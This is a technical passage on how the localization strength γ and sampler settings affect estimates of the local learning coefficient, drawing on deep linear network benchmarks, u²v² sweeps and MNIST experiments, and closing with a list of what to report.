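Some samplers give each parameter its own step size. The RMSProp version of SGLD divides a parameter's step size by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, and scales the noise to match. If these scales were fixed and applied to the Gaussian's pull as well, the equilibrium distribution would stay the same, but the chain would approach it differently. A parameter whose gradients are 100 times smaller gets a step size 100 times larger, so a chain of the same length spreads 10 times further along it, and the Gaussian starts to limit that spread in 100 times fewer steps.

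Preconditioning stretches a short chain's neighbourhood along the parameters with small gradients. This brings more soft directions into the estimate, but it also makes distant basins easier to reach along those parameters. The benefit is partial because the flat directions of a network often involve many parameters at once. The scales also change as the chain moves, and implementations often omit the correction needed for exact sampling.

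*From Global to Local* finds that RMSProp scaling gives accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. It also compares both samplers on the attention heads of a four-layer language model, where the true coefficients are unknown. The RMSProp estimates were more consistent over training. Steps that were too large caused obvious numerical failures with RMSProp scaling, whereas with plain SGLD they could produce plausible but wrong estimates. In a short chain, however, the two samplers explore neighbourhoods of different shapes even with the same γ, ε and T, so a γ chosen for one may not isolate the same basin for the other.

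## Tests on models whose learning coefficient is known

Researchers need a model whose learning coefficient they can find by another method to measure the combined error of the Gaussian and the sampler. Most networks are too large for this, because the exact calculation needs Hironaka's change of coordinates, which is intractable for them. Deep linear networks are the main exception.

### Aoyagi's formula

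A deep linear network with N layers multiplies its input by a product of N matrices, which is itself a single matrix. Many different sets of factors give the same product, so the network's minima form a complicated set with singular points.

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks when they learn a linear target of rank r. In general, the formula depends on r, the input and output widths, and the widths of the narrowest layers. If every layer has width d, it simplifies to

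λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N)

where a is the whole number from 1 to N that makes (N + 1)(d − r) − a divisible by N. The first term is half the number of free parameters in a d × d matrix of rank r. The second comes from the d − r dimensions that the target does not use, and it shrinks from (d − r)²/2 for one layer towards half of that as layers are added. The third term is never more than N/16.

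For example, with width 100 and a target of rank 50, λ falls from 5,000 for one layer to 4,687.5 for two and 4,437.5 for ten, while the number of parameters grows from 10,000 to 100,000. A regular model with 100,000 parameters would have a coefficient of 50,000, so an estimator based only on the parameter count would be about 11 times too high for the ten-layer network.

The formula gives the global coefficient, and the LLC at a particular optimal parameter can be higher. For example, in a network with two layers of width 10 and a target of zero, the LLC is 37.5 when both matrices are zero. When the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, the network still outputs zero for every input, but the LLC is 50 because the loss is quadratic in the 100 entries of the first matrix and flat in the 100 entries of the second.

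### Random networks up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. The networks had between 2 and 40 layers and widths between 5 and 3,000, depending on the class. Each matrix had a probability of ½ of having its rank lowered to a random value. They then used each network to label its own dataset, so that w* fitted the data exactly.

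They set γ to 1 throughout. They chose the step size and chain length separately for each class, and the step size fell by a factor of 25 from the smallest networks to the largest. The six classes contain 99, 100, 100, 99, 93 and 54 runs. Some runs are missing because computing resources were limited, and others because their chains diverged.

Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't tabulate them. They describe the estimates as accurate for models with up to 100 million parameters, both at the parameters they generated and at points that training reached.

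The test makes the method look somewhat better than it may be elsewhere, because the plots leave out the chains that diverged and the researchers' advice on choosing settings comes largely from their experience with deep linear networks. For example, they recommend a step size at which an exactly corrected sampler would accept 90 to 95% of the proposed steps.

The test used only one value of γ, which gave good results with these chains, so it can't show how much the value matters. Because the chains were too short for the Gaussian to act in flat directions, a much weaker Gaussian would probably have given almost the same estimates.

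Every w* in the main test was a global minimum with a loss of essentially zero, so the test avoids the hardest case for localization, in which a neighbouring basin has a lower loss. At worst, the estimate could drift towards the global coefficient.

That drift would have been hard to notice, because the reference value was the global coefficient. If no matrix has its rank lowered, the minima near w* form a smooth surface, and the LLC equals the global coefficient. Otherwise they can differ. For example, if a network has two layers of width 50, with one invertible matrix and one of rank 25, the LLC is 1,250 and the global coefficient is about 1,172, a gap of 7%. If the second matrix has rank 5 instead, the LLC is still 1,250, but the global coefficient is about 997, a gap of 25%. An estimate that matched the reference value at such a point would underestimate λ(w*).

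### A comparison with full-gradient sampling

The same test on deep linear networks first appeared in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, with the same caveat about local and global coefficients. That paper also checks the sampler on a nonlinear network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and ten outputs, or about 800 weights. It compares SGLD, using minibatches of 32, with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the full gradient and accepts or rejects each step to remove the error from the finite step size. Across datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two methods gave almost identical estimates, and SGLD needed much less computation on the larger datasets.

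Nobody knows the true coefficient of this network, so the comparison tests one sampler against another. It shows that minibatches and uncorrected steps did not distort the estimate in this small network, but it provides little evidence about γ. The description of the experiment gives γ = 1 for SGLD and gives no value for MALA. If both samplers used the same Gaussian, they would agree even if γ = 1 were a poor choice. If MALA ran without one, the agreement would suggest that a Gaussian of strength 1 made little difference over those chains.

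The paper's third test uses a symmetry instead of a known value. Multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by α and dividing those of the layer before it by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the LLC must stay the same. The estimate stayed the same, within statistical error, as α varied over eight orders of magnitude. The researchers set a separate step size for each layer by hand to keep the chains stable.

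The exact localized posterior with a fixed, moderate γ would fail this test. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10,000 divides its curvatures by 10⁸, which would put almost all of them below the threshold γ/(nβ) and lower the estimate. The invariance therefore means that the Gaussian was too weak to affect chains of that length, or that the researchers rescaled it along with the weights. It does not show that an estimate with an active Gaussian is invariant.

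### Special and generic parameters

*From Global to Local* removes the ambiguity between local and global coefficients by choosing optimal parameters whose local coefficient it can calculate. This calculation uses a 2024 result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi, who showed that the ranks of all the partial products of the weight matrices determine the local coefficient at an optimal parameter.

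A *special* parameter starts with the same simple matrix in every layer, with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Random invertible matrices then change the basis at each layer, which leaves all the ranks unchanged. The LLC at such a point equals the global coefficient, so Aoyagi's formula applies. A *generic* parameter starts with a separately chosen rank for each layer, and each layer's rows and columns are shuffled before the change of basis. The LLC there is half the codimension of the largest smooth piece of the set of minima that passes through the point, where the codimension is the number of directions leading off that piece. Finding this piece requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which becomes infeasible for large networks.

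| | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Network sizes | 100,000 to 100 million, plus a small class for comparison | up to about 10,000 |
| Layers | 2 to 40 | 2 to 5 |
| Widths | 50 to 3,000 (5 to 50 in the small class) | 5 to 50 |
| Reference value | Global coefficient, equal to the LLC | LLC at that point |
| γ | 1 | 1 |

For each combination of sampler and settings, the benchmark uses 100 random learning problems, a million data points, β = 1/log n, minibatches of 500 and one chain of 50,000 steps, and it discards the first 90% of the chain. It varies the step size but not γ.

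The benchmark covers five samplers. Three are plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp scaling, and a similar version modelled on the Adam optimizer. The other two are SGHMC, which adds momentum, and SGNHT, which also adjusts the friction during the run to compensate for gradient noise.

#### Errors at special parameters

All five samplers reached an average error near zero at some step size. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions worked over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

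These two samplers also ranked the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. Their rankings became reliable at smaller step sizes than their estimates did. A chain that underestimates every coefficient may therefore still rank networks correctly, which is enough for many uses of the LLC.

A chain that starts at a special parameter and moves along the set of minima cannot reach a point with a lower coefficient. These runs therefore test whether the sampler and a Gaussian of strength 1 recover the coefficient when no neighbouring point can lower the estimate, but not whether the estimate is local.

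#### Errors at generic parameters

The researchers compared the two kinds of parameter in the small class of networks. They plotted the errors and described them as follows.

| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with high variance | Accurate |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate, less precise | Accurate, more precise |
| RMSProp and Adam versions | Little or mild overestimation | Consistently too high |

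For every sampler, the estimates varied more at special parameters than at generic ones. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall in this size class. The researchers have no explanation for the overestimates at generic parameters, and they could not check whether this ranking holds for larger networks.

For each sampler, they used the step size that gave the best average accuracy, which they could find only because they knew the true learning coefficients. The errors therefore show how accurate a well-tuned sampler can be, but this tuning isn't possible on an ordinary network, whose learning coefficient is unknown.

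The geometry of special parameters may explain SGLD's underestimates. In the dimensions the target does not use, every layer is zero, so with N layers the loss there grows only like the 2N-th power of the distance. A short chain may not spread far enough for the loss to confine it. Larger steps would help it spread, but the researchers found that they did not improve the estimates much and made more runs fail numerically. They do not report trying longer chains.

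#### Does the benchmark show that the estimate is local?

The generic parameters can test this. If the samples drifted to more degenerate points, the estimates there would be too low. Instead, SGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT were accurate, and the other two samplers gave estimates that were too high.

However, the Gaussian is unlikely to be the reason. In the earlier network with two layers of width 10 and a target of zero, the LLC is 50 at a w* where the first matrix is zero and the second has ten singular values equal to 1. Shrinking five of those singular values to zero moves the weights a distance of √5 and lowers the LLC to 37.5. By the rule for two basins with equal loss, the crossover is where γ × 5/2 equals 12.5 × log(nβ), which gives γ ≈ 56 for a million samples. At width 50, the same calculation gives about 280.

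A Gaussian strength of 1 is far below both values, so an exact sampler would give an estimate close to the global coefficient. If the estimates at generic parameters match the local coefficient, the chains must have been too short to move far from w*.

The gap between the two coefficients is also often small. A rough calculation for wide two-layer networks generated this way shows that the LLC exceeds the global coefficient in about 60% of cases. The gap averages only about 3% of the coefficient over all the networks, although it can reach a third. An estimator that drifted to the global value would therefore look fairly accurate on most of these networks. A stricter test would pick the parameters with the largest gaps and repeat the runs at several values of γ, with longer chains.

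#### What deep linear networks leave out

Deep linear networks are also a lenient test of γ. *From Global to Local* points out that their learning coefficient is always half the local codimension, although in general half the codimension is only an upper bound. The loss x⁴, for example, constrains one direction but has a coefficient of ¼ instead of ½. At typical minima of a deep linear network, the loss is quadratic in every constrained direction, so the test leaves out the flatter directions, which need the weakest Gaussian.

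Lau and colleagues use a model without this restriction to make a point about complexity. Its output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are fixed functions and w is the only parameter. The solution that computes f₂ has a learning coefficient of 1/16. If the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1, the excess loss is w¹⁶. For a million samples, the exact localized posterior gives an estimate about 8% too low at γ = 1 and more than 50% too low at γ = 10. The range of 1 to 10 that they suggest for troublesome runs would therefore include both a good choice and a bad one for this model.

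### Varying the width on u²v²

Cai varies the Gaussian, but on a loss with only two parameters, u²v². The value of nβ is 10,000, and the Gaussian is centred at (0.2, 0.2), close to the two lines of minima but not on either. Cai runs each chain for 100,000 steps with exact gradients and discards the first 30%. The estimate subtracts the true minimum loss, zero, from the mean loss, rather than subtracting the loss at the centre.

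The table gives Cai's averages over five runs. The last column gives the exact value from the Bessel-function formula for a Gaussian centred on the crossing. Both would approach the learning coefficient, 0.5, as nβ goes to infinity.

| Width | γ | Cai's estimate | Exact value, centred on the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 1.73 ± 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.49 ± 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.31 |
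| 0.5 | 4 | 0.38 ± 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.39 ± 0.07 | 0.46 |

#### Narrow Gaussians

At a width of 0.05, the nearest minimum is four widths from the centre. The loss pushes the samples downhill, the Gaussian pulls them back, and the two forces balance near (0.12, 0.12). The loss there is about 0.00019, and multiplying it by nβ gives 1.9, close to the measured 1.73. So the estimate mostly reflects how far up the slope the Gaussian holds the samples.

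At a width of 0.1, the estimate is 0.49, which almost equals the asymptotic value, but only by coincidence. The slope still raises the estimate, while the narrow Gaussian lowers it, as the exact value of 0.18 for a centred Gaussian shows. A researcher who chose the width that best reproduced the known answer would pick this one.

Once the width reaches 0.2, the samples can reach the lines of minima, and the slope matters much less. The remaining effect is mainly that of the Gaussian within the basin, and weakening the Gaussian further raises the estimate slowly.

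#### The plateau

At widths of 1 and above, the estimate stays between 0.39 and 0.40, while the exact value rises slowly. Cai therefore describes the plateau as a useful observation about this sampler and this problem, not as proof that the estimate is independent of the width.

The plateau starts where it does because of the chain length. With Cai's step size of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the noise can carry a chain about 1 unit along a flat line over 100,000 steps, so a Gaussian much wider than that hardly affects the chain. At widths of 20 and 50, the averages and their spreads are the same to four decimal places. The plateau therefore shows that the chain was insensitive to γ, although the exact posterior does depend on it.

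The sweep is also too noisy to rule out the predicted rise, which is smaller than the spread between runs. The same sampler is much more precise on the quadratic loss u², where Cai measured 0.5275 and the exact prediction for that step size is 0.526. The 5% excess over ½ comes from the finite step size.

Cai also varied the step size, with the width fixed at 2 and the number of steps at 100,000. With steps 500 times smaller, the estimate rose to 3.3. That chain spread by only about 0.04 and was still descending from the starting point, so a short chain with a weak Gaussian fails in much the same way as a long chain with a narrow one. With steps ten times larger than the default, the estimate was 0.52, again close to the asymptotic value. However, the sampler was inaccurate at that step size, and the variance-based estimate was 3.1.

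Cai's sweep can show how a Gaussian that is too narrow distorts the estimate when its centre is not a minimum, but not which γ isolates a basin. Every minimum of u²v² has the same coefficient, so the correct value would still be 0.5 if the chain moved from one minimum to another.

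## Localization strength in trained networks

For a network trained on images or text, we can only change γ and see how far the estimate moves. Few researchers have published such a test. The most detailed is in a single-author preprint from June 2026, in which Cai tested five small networks with the same architecture, all trained on the MNIST digits.

### An estimate from the variance of the loss

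Cai relies mostly on Imai's estimate V, which is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss. V approaches λ because, for a fixed γ, the derivative of the mean loss with respect to nβ is minus the variance of the loss. Near a minimum, the mean excess loss is about λ/(nβ), whose derivative is −λ/(nβ)², so the variance is about λ/(nβ)².

V does not use the loss at w*, so it is helpful in the middle of training, when w* is not a minimum and the loss there is a poor reference point.

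V is sensitive to noise in the measured loss. Measuring each loss on a minibatch adds noise to the variance, which V multiplies by (nβ)². At nβ = 10,000, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 adds 100 to V. Cai therefore measures the loss 512 times at each step of the chain, on independent minibatches of 64 images. Cai uses the scatter of these measurements to estimate how much noise remains in their average, and subtracts its contribution from V. In a test with artificial noise, this correction reduced V from 6.8 to 0.58 on u² and from 6.7 to 0.43 on u²v². The calculated values were 0.55 and 0.42.

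### Five MNIST networks at four widths

Cai trained the networks for 100 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent and ran five chains of 100,000 steps with nβ = 10,000 at each checkpoint.

Cai sets the localization width to c‖w*‖/√d, a multiplier c times the typical size of a weight, instead of using a fixed γ. At the default c = 1, the Gaussian alone would move each weight by about the size of a typical weight, putting the samples about as far from w* as w* is from the zero vector. If the networks started from PyTorch's default initialization, this width corresponds to a γ of roughly 1,000 to 2,500 before training.

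At epochs 1, 40 and 100, Cai repeated the measurement with four multipliers, so γ varied by a factor of 64. The table gives the corrected V, averaged over the five networks.

| Multiplier c | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 | Networks in which V rose from epoch 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 64 | 70 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | 5 of 5 |
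| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | 4 of 5 |

At epoch 100, V grows almost 13-fold across the four widths without reaching a plateau. Successive doublings of the width multiply V by 3.3, 2.5 and 1.6. On a quadratic loss, each doubling would multiply V by 16 if every curvature were far below the threshold, and by 1 if every curvature were far above it. The measured factors suggest that many curvatures lie near the threshold at every width Cai tried.

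The usual estimate, computed from the mean loss, is probably just as sensitive to γ. At epoch 100 and c = 1 it is 373, which is 145 more than V. On a quadratic loss, this gap implies that doubling γ would lower the usual estimate by roughly 100.

The checkpoints also become harder to tell apart as the Gaussian widens. V at epoch 1 is 17 times its value at epoch 100 for c = 0.5, but only 1.4 times for c = 4. At c = 4, the displacement contributes about 16 times as much to a sample's squared weights as w* does. The samples drawn around different checkpoints are mostly random weights, shifted wherever the loss constrains them, so similar estimates are unsurprising and provide little information about the basin of any one checkpoint.

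Even at the default width, the samples have much higher loss than the trained network w*. An estimate of 373 at nβ = 10,000 implies an average loss of about 0.054, compared with 0.016 at w*. Based on Cai's other figures, the lowest loss along the chains was about 0.045.

#### The late rise

V falls early in training and rises later. The rise appears in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, although at c = 4 the rise averages 53 with a standard deviation of 74. At the default width, V falls by 86 to 88% in all five networks, reaches its minimum between epochs 37 and 49, and then rises by 28 to 39%.

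This is good evidence that the rise does not depend on one choice of γ. It is weaker evidence about when the rise begins, because Cai tested the other widths at only three checkpoints. A trough at epoch 25 or epoch 60 could produce the same pattern.

The cause of the rise is also unclear. Cai used the gradient at the checkpoint to fit the part of the loss that changes linearly along the chain, then removed that part. V then rose in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai does not treat the remainder as a measure of curvature, because it is strongly correlated with the linear part. Still, the test does not support the idea that the rise reflects the geometry of a minimum.

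Without the noise correction, even the direction of the late change depends on the width. The late change in the uncorrected V is −346, −242, −8 and +76, in order, as c increases from 0.5 to 4. The usual estimate rises in all 20 combinations, but it has no trough at the default width because it starts at a large negative value and climbs.

### Negative estimates early in training

At epoch 1 and the default width, the usual estimate averages −3,161. The networks had a training loss of 0.793 at that point. Dividing −3,161 by nβ gives −0.316, so the samples had an average loss of about 0.48, which ordinary training took most of another epoch to reach.

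The sampler lowered the loss because it was also training the network. Each step moves the weights by 0.05 times the gradient, while Cai trained the networks with a learning rate of 0.01. The Gaussian pull and the added noise limit how far the loss can fall, but at epoch 1 the gradient was still large.

V was 1,385 at the same checkpoint, compared with the 3,161 that an exactly linear loss would give. The lower value suggests that the loss levelled off as the samples moved downhill.

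The usual estimate becomes positive between epochs 8 and 9, when the slope's effect becomes smaller than the curvature's. This can happen without any special change in the network, so the estimate of +15 at epoch 9 is no more trustworthy than the −3 at epoch 8.

Changing the reference loss does not solve the problem. At epoch 1, the same samples give an estimate of 235 if we subtract the lowest loss on the chain, and 4,323 if we subtract the lowest loss that the sampler found around the final network. At epoch 100, both give 91, while the usual reference gives 373.

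*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports the same effect in milder form. Estimates early in training were small and could be negative.

Other researchers have found stable estimates throughout training. Hoogland and colleagues call this surprising in the appendices of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) and leave the explanation open. One idea they raise is that the estimator gives the learning coefficient of some other function with a critical point at the current parameters, w*. Adding the Gaussian term to the loss does not produce such a function, because the term has zero gradient at w* and leaves the slope there unchanged.

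A simpler explanation is that the estimates for their two-layer language model may have been stable mainly because a small nβ and a strong Gaussian made them insensitive to slopes. The model had nβ ≈ 22 and γ = 100, for which the formula for a linear loss with gradient g gives −4.7‖g‖². With Cai's settings, the same gradient would give about −50,000‖g‖². A small nβ and a strong Gaussian also make the estimates insensitive to soft directions.

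### Published settings

The table compares the settings researchers have used on trained networks. The "threshold" column gives the larger of two curvature thresholds, one set by the Gaussian and the other by the chain's length.

| Model | γ | nβ | Sampling | Threshold | Effect of changing γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 100,000 parameters (Cai) | roughly 100 to 9,000 | 10,000 | 5 chains, 100,000 steps | 0.01 to 0.9 (Gaussian) | V at epoch 100 rose 13-fold as γ fell 64-fold |
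| MNIST, 1.9 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 100 | 5,500 | 4 chains, 400 steps | 0.09 (chain) | None reported |
| ResNet18 (Lau and colleagues) | 1 | 4,600 | 3,000 steps | 0.7 (chain) | None reported |
| One-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 300 | 22 | 200 steps per chain | 14 (Gaussian) | None reported |
| Two-layer language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 100 | 22 | 20 chains, 200 steps | 4.6 (Gaussian) | None reported |
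| Regression transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | 67 | 67 | 10 chains, 5,000 steps | 1 (Gaussian) | Chains escaped to better optima when γ was too small |
| Regression transformer (Carroll and colleagues) | 0.01 | 30 | 8 chains, 4,000 steps | 0.3 (chain) | None reported |
| Physics-informed network (*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*) | 1 | 46 | 2 chains, adaptive sampler | 0.02 (Gaussian) | Varied the noise scale instead |

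These values of γ differ by a factor of up to almost a million, and γ alone is a poor guide to the neighbourhood sampled. The two studies of regression transformers used values almost 7,000 times apart, but their thresholds differ only by a factor of about 3, because the short chains in one study confined the samples about as much as the Gaussian did in the other. The thresholds are also not strictly comparable between models, because the same curvature means something different under a different loss or parameterization.

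The language models have the highest curvature thresholds. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the minibatch size, instead of the standard n/log n. With the standard choice, a larger dataset requires smaller steps, which require larger minibatches and longer chains. But lowering nβ raises the threshold. With 1.3 million training sequences, the standard nβ would be about 92,000, and γ = 100 would give a threshold of about 0.001 instead of 4.6.

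Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue in the regression transformers, so we can check whether the LLC estimate had become a measure of sharpness. From about step 20,000, both Hessian measures fell while the estimate was still rising, and they did not show three of the four stage boundaries that the estimate identified. This suggests that the Gaussian was not strong enough to reduce the estimate to sharpness, although a nonzero slope in the loss at the checkpoints could also make the estimate differ from the Hessian measures.

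#### A plateau in a physics-informed network

Barajas-Solano estimated the learning coefficient of the physics-informed network, which solves a heat equation and has 20,601 parameters. The estimate was about 9.5 across several batch sizes, learning rates and random starts. The loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², where σ is the assumed standard deviation of the error in the equation. With γ fixed at 1, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raised the estimate only slightly, although it multiplies the loss by 100. On a quadratic loss, this has the same effect on the estimate as reducing γ by a factor of 100.

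An estimate that barely changes over a 100-fold range may still not describe the trained solution. At σ = 1, an estimate of 9.5 means that the samples had an average squared error of about 0.41, whereas one trained network had a squared error of about 0.00002. Networks of this size typically start with weights of around 0.1, and the Gaussian had a width of 1. A neighbourhood this broad could give the same estimate around many different solutions. Its width could therefore explain the agreement between runs just as well as Barajas-Solano's interpretation, that training always reaches the same flat region.

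At σ = 0.01 the estimates were often negative, and Barajas-Solano rejected that setting. A small σ makes the estimate more local, but it also magnifies the effect of any remaining distance from the minimum. For a squared error of 0.00002, the lowest possible estimate is about −0.0004 at σ = 1 and about −4 at σ = 0.01.

### Choosing γ

For troublesome runs, Lau and colleagues combine a γ of 1 to 10 with a gradually smaller step size and a longer chain. They treat a negative estimate as the main sign that γ may be too small. A γ that is too large gives no visible symptom, because the loss curve still flattens, usually faster than with a smaller γ, and the estimate stays positive and stable.

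Hoogland and colleagues' rule is to make γ as small as possible without letting the chains escape to better optima nearby, and β as large as possible up to 1/log n. They tried a grid of settings on the final checkpoint, then checked the chosen ones on some earlier checkpoints, because chains can diverge earlier in training with settings that work at the end.

To spot failures, they plot the running estimate along each chain. It explodes if the gradient term is too large, keeps climbing if the step size is too small, and drops when a chain escapes to a better optimum. An escape to a more degenerate basin with the same loss would probably go unnoticed, because the estimate would only settle at a slightly lower value. The plots also cannot show that γ is too large.

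The best γ depends on what the samples are for. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* uses the same kind of sampling to estimate how much each training example affects a network's predictions. In a deep linear network, the results changed smoothly with γ, and γ = 5,000 agreed best with retraining without the example. Agreement with retraining is not a reason to use the same γ for the LLC.

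#### Comparing networks under shared settings

For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues had no true values to calibrate against, so they compared only networks that differed in a single factor, such as batch size. They chose the sampler's settings in one calibration run for each set of experiments and used them for every checkpoint in that set. Otherwise, a difference in the estimates could come from different sampler settings.

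The same logic applies to the loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trains models with a loss whose adjustable parameters differ between runs, so it estimates every LLC with one fixed loss to compare the models.

The same settings will not suit every network. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand, and they say these were too rare to change the curves. If negative estimates were more common, removing only those would bias the average upwards, most of all for the training setup that produced the most.

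The same γ may not give two networks comparable neighbourhoods. ResNet18 uses batch normalization, which makes the output insensitive to the overall scale of many of its weights. Doubling such weights leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature by four, which can push directions below the threshold and lower the estimate. Gradient steps tend to enlarge these weights, and larger learning rates enlarge them faster. Weight growth could therefore explain part of the fall in the estimate at higher learning rates. Cai's choice of a width proportional to the weights' size reduces this problem, but it uses one scale for all layers.

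In the weight-penalty experiments, Lau and colleagues trained the networks on the loss plus α‖w‖² but sampled using the loss alone. At a minimum of the combined function, the gradient of the loss is −2αw, so the sampler can lower the loss by making the weights larger. This lowers the estimate, and for weights of a given size the effect grows with α. They found lower estimates with stronger penalties, and this effect may explain some of that trend.

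### Do rankings survive a change of γ?

Researchers often accept that the size of an estimate depends on γ but expect rankings and turning points to stay the same as γ changes. For a quadratic loss, each direction's contribution to the estimate rises with its curvature. So if each network's curvatures are sorted from largest to smallest, and network B's curvature is at least as large as network A's at every position, B's estimate is at least as high as A's for every γ.

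The ranking can change if the sorted lists of curvatures cross. Suppose A has 100 directions with curvature 1, B has 60 with curvature 10 and 80 with curvature 0.01, and all their other directions are flat.

| Threshold γ/(nβ) | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 45.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.001 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| True LLC | 50 | 70 |

B ranks higher at the two extremes and lower in between. A curve over training can change shape in the same way if some directions become steeper while others flatten.

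Cai's results mostly support the expectation about rankings. At all four widths, V is highest at epoch 1, lower at epoch 100 and lowest at epoch 40. However, the ratios between these values change greatly with width, and the values are close together at the largest width. The evidence for turning points is weaker, since the curves for V and the usual estimate have different shapes even at the same γ.

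Hoogland and colleagues found the same main stages across all five random seeds for each kind of model. They place the stage boundaries where the slope of a smoothed curve reaches zero, and note that the result depends on the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and the tolerance for a zero slope. They do not report how the boundaries change with γ.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing the weights at lower precision, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This independently supports using the estimate to compare checkpoints, but it does not test the estimate's absolute size, because the relationship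 would stay linear if a poor γ multiplied every estimate by the same factor.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to tell which neighbourhood an estimate describes.

- The value of γ in the term (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², together with nβ. Hoogland and colleagues' text gives γ = 100 for the two-layer language model, but their table gives 200, next to a symbol that they define as εγ/2. Read literally, the table would imply γ = 400,000.
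- The step size and the variance of the added noise, the number of steps and chains, the steps discarded, and any rescaling of individual parameters. In short runs these matter more than γ does.
- The typical displacement of a weight in the samples, compared with both the localization width and the typical size of a weight.
- The average loss of the samples beside the loss at w*. This shows at once whether the samples are still good solutions to the task.
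- The loss used for sampling, if it differs from the training loss, and the size of its gradient at w*.
- The estimates at several values of γ, including some at least ten times smaller and larger, for every network or checkpoint in the comparison. If the chains are too short for the Gaussian to act, the sweep should vary their length as well.
- The number of negative or diverged runs, and whether the average includes them.
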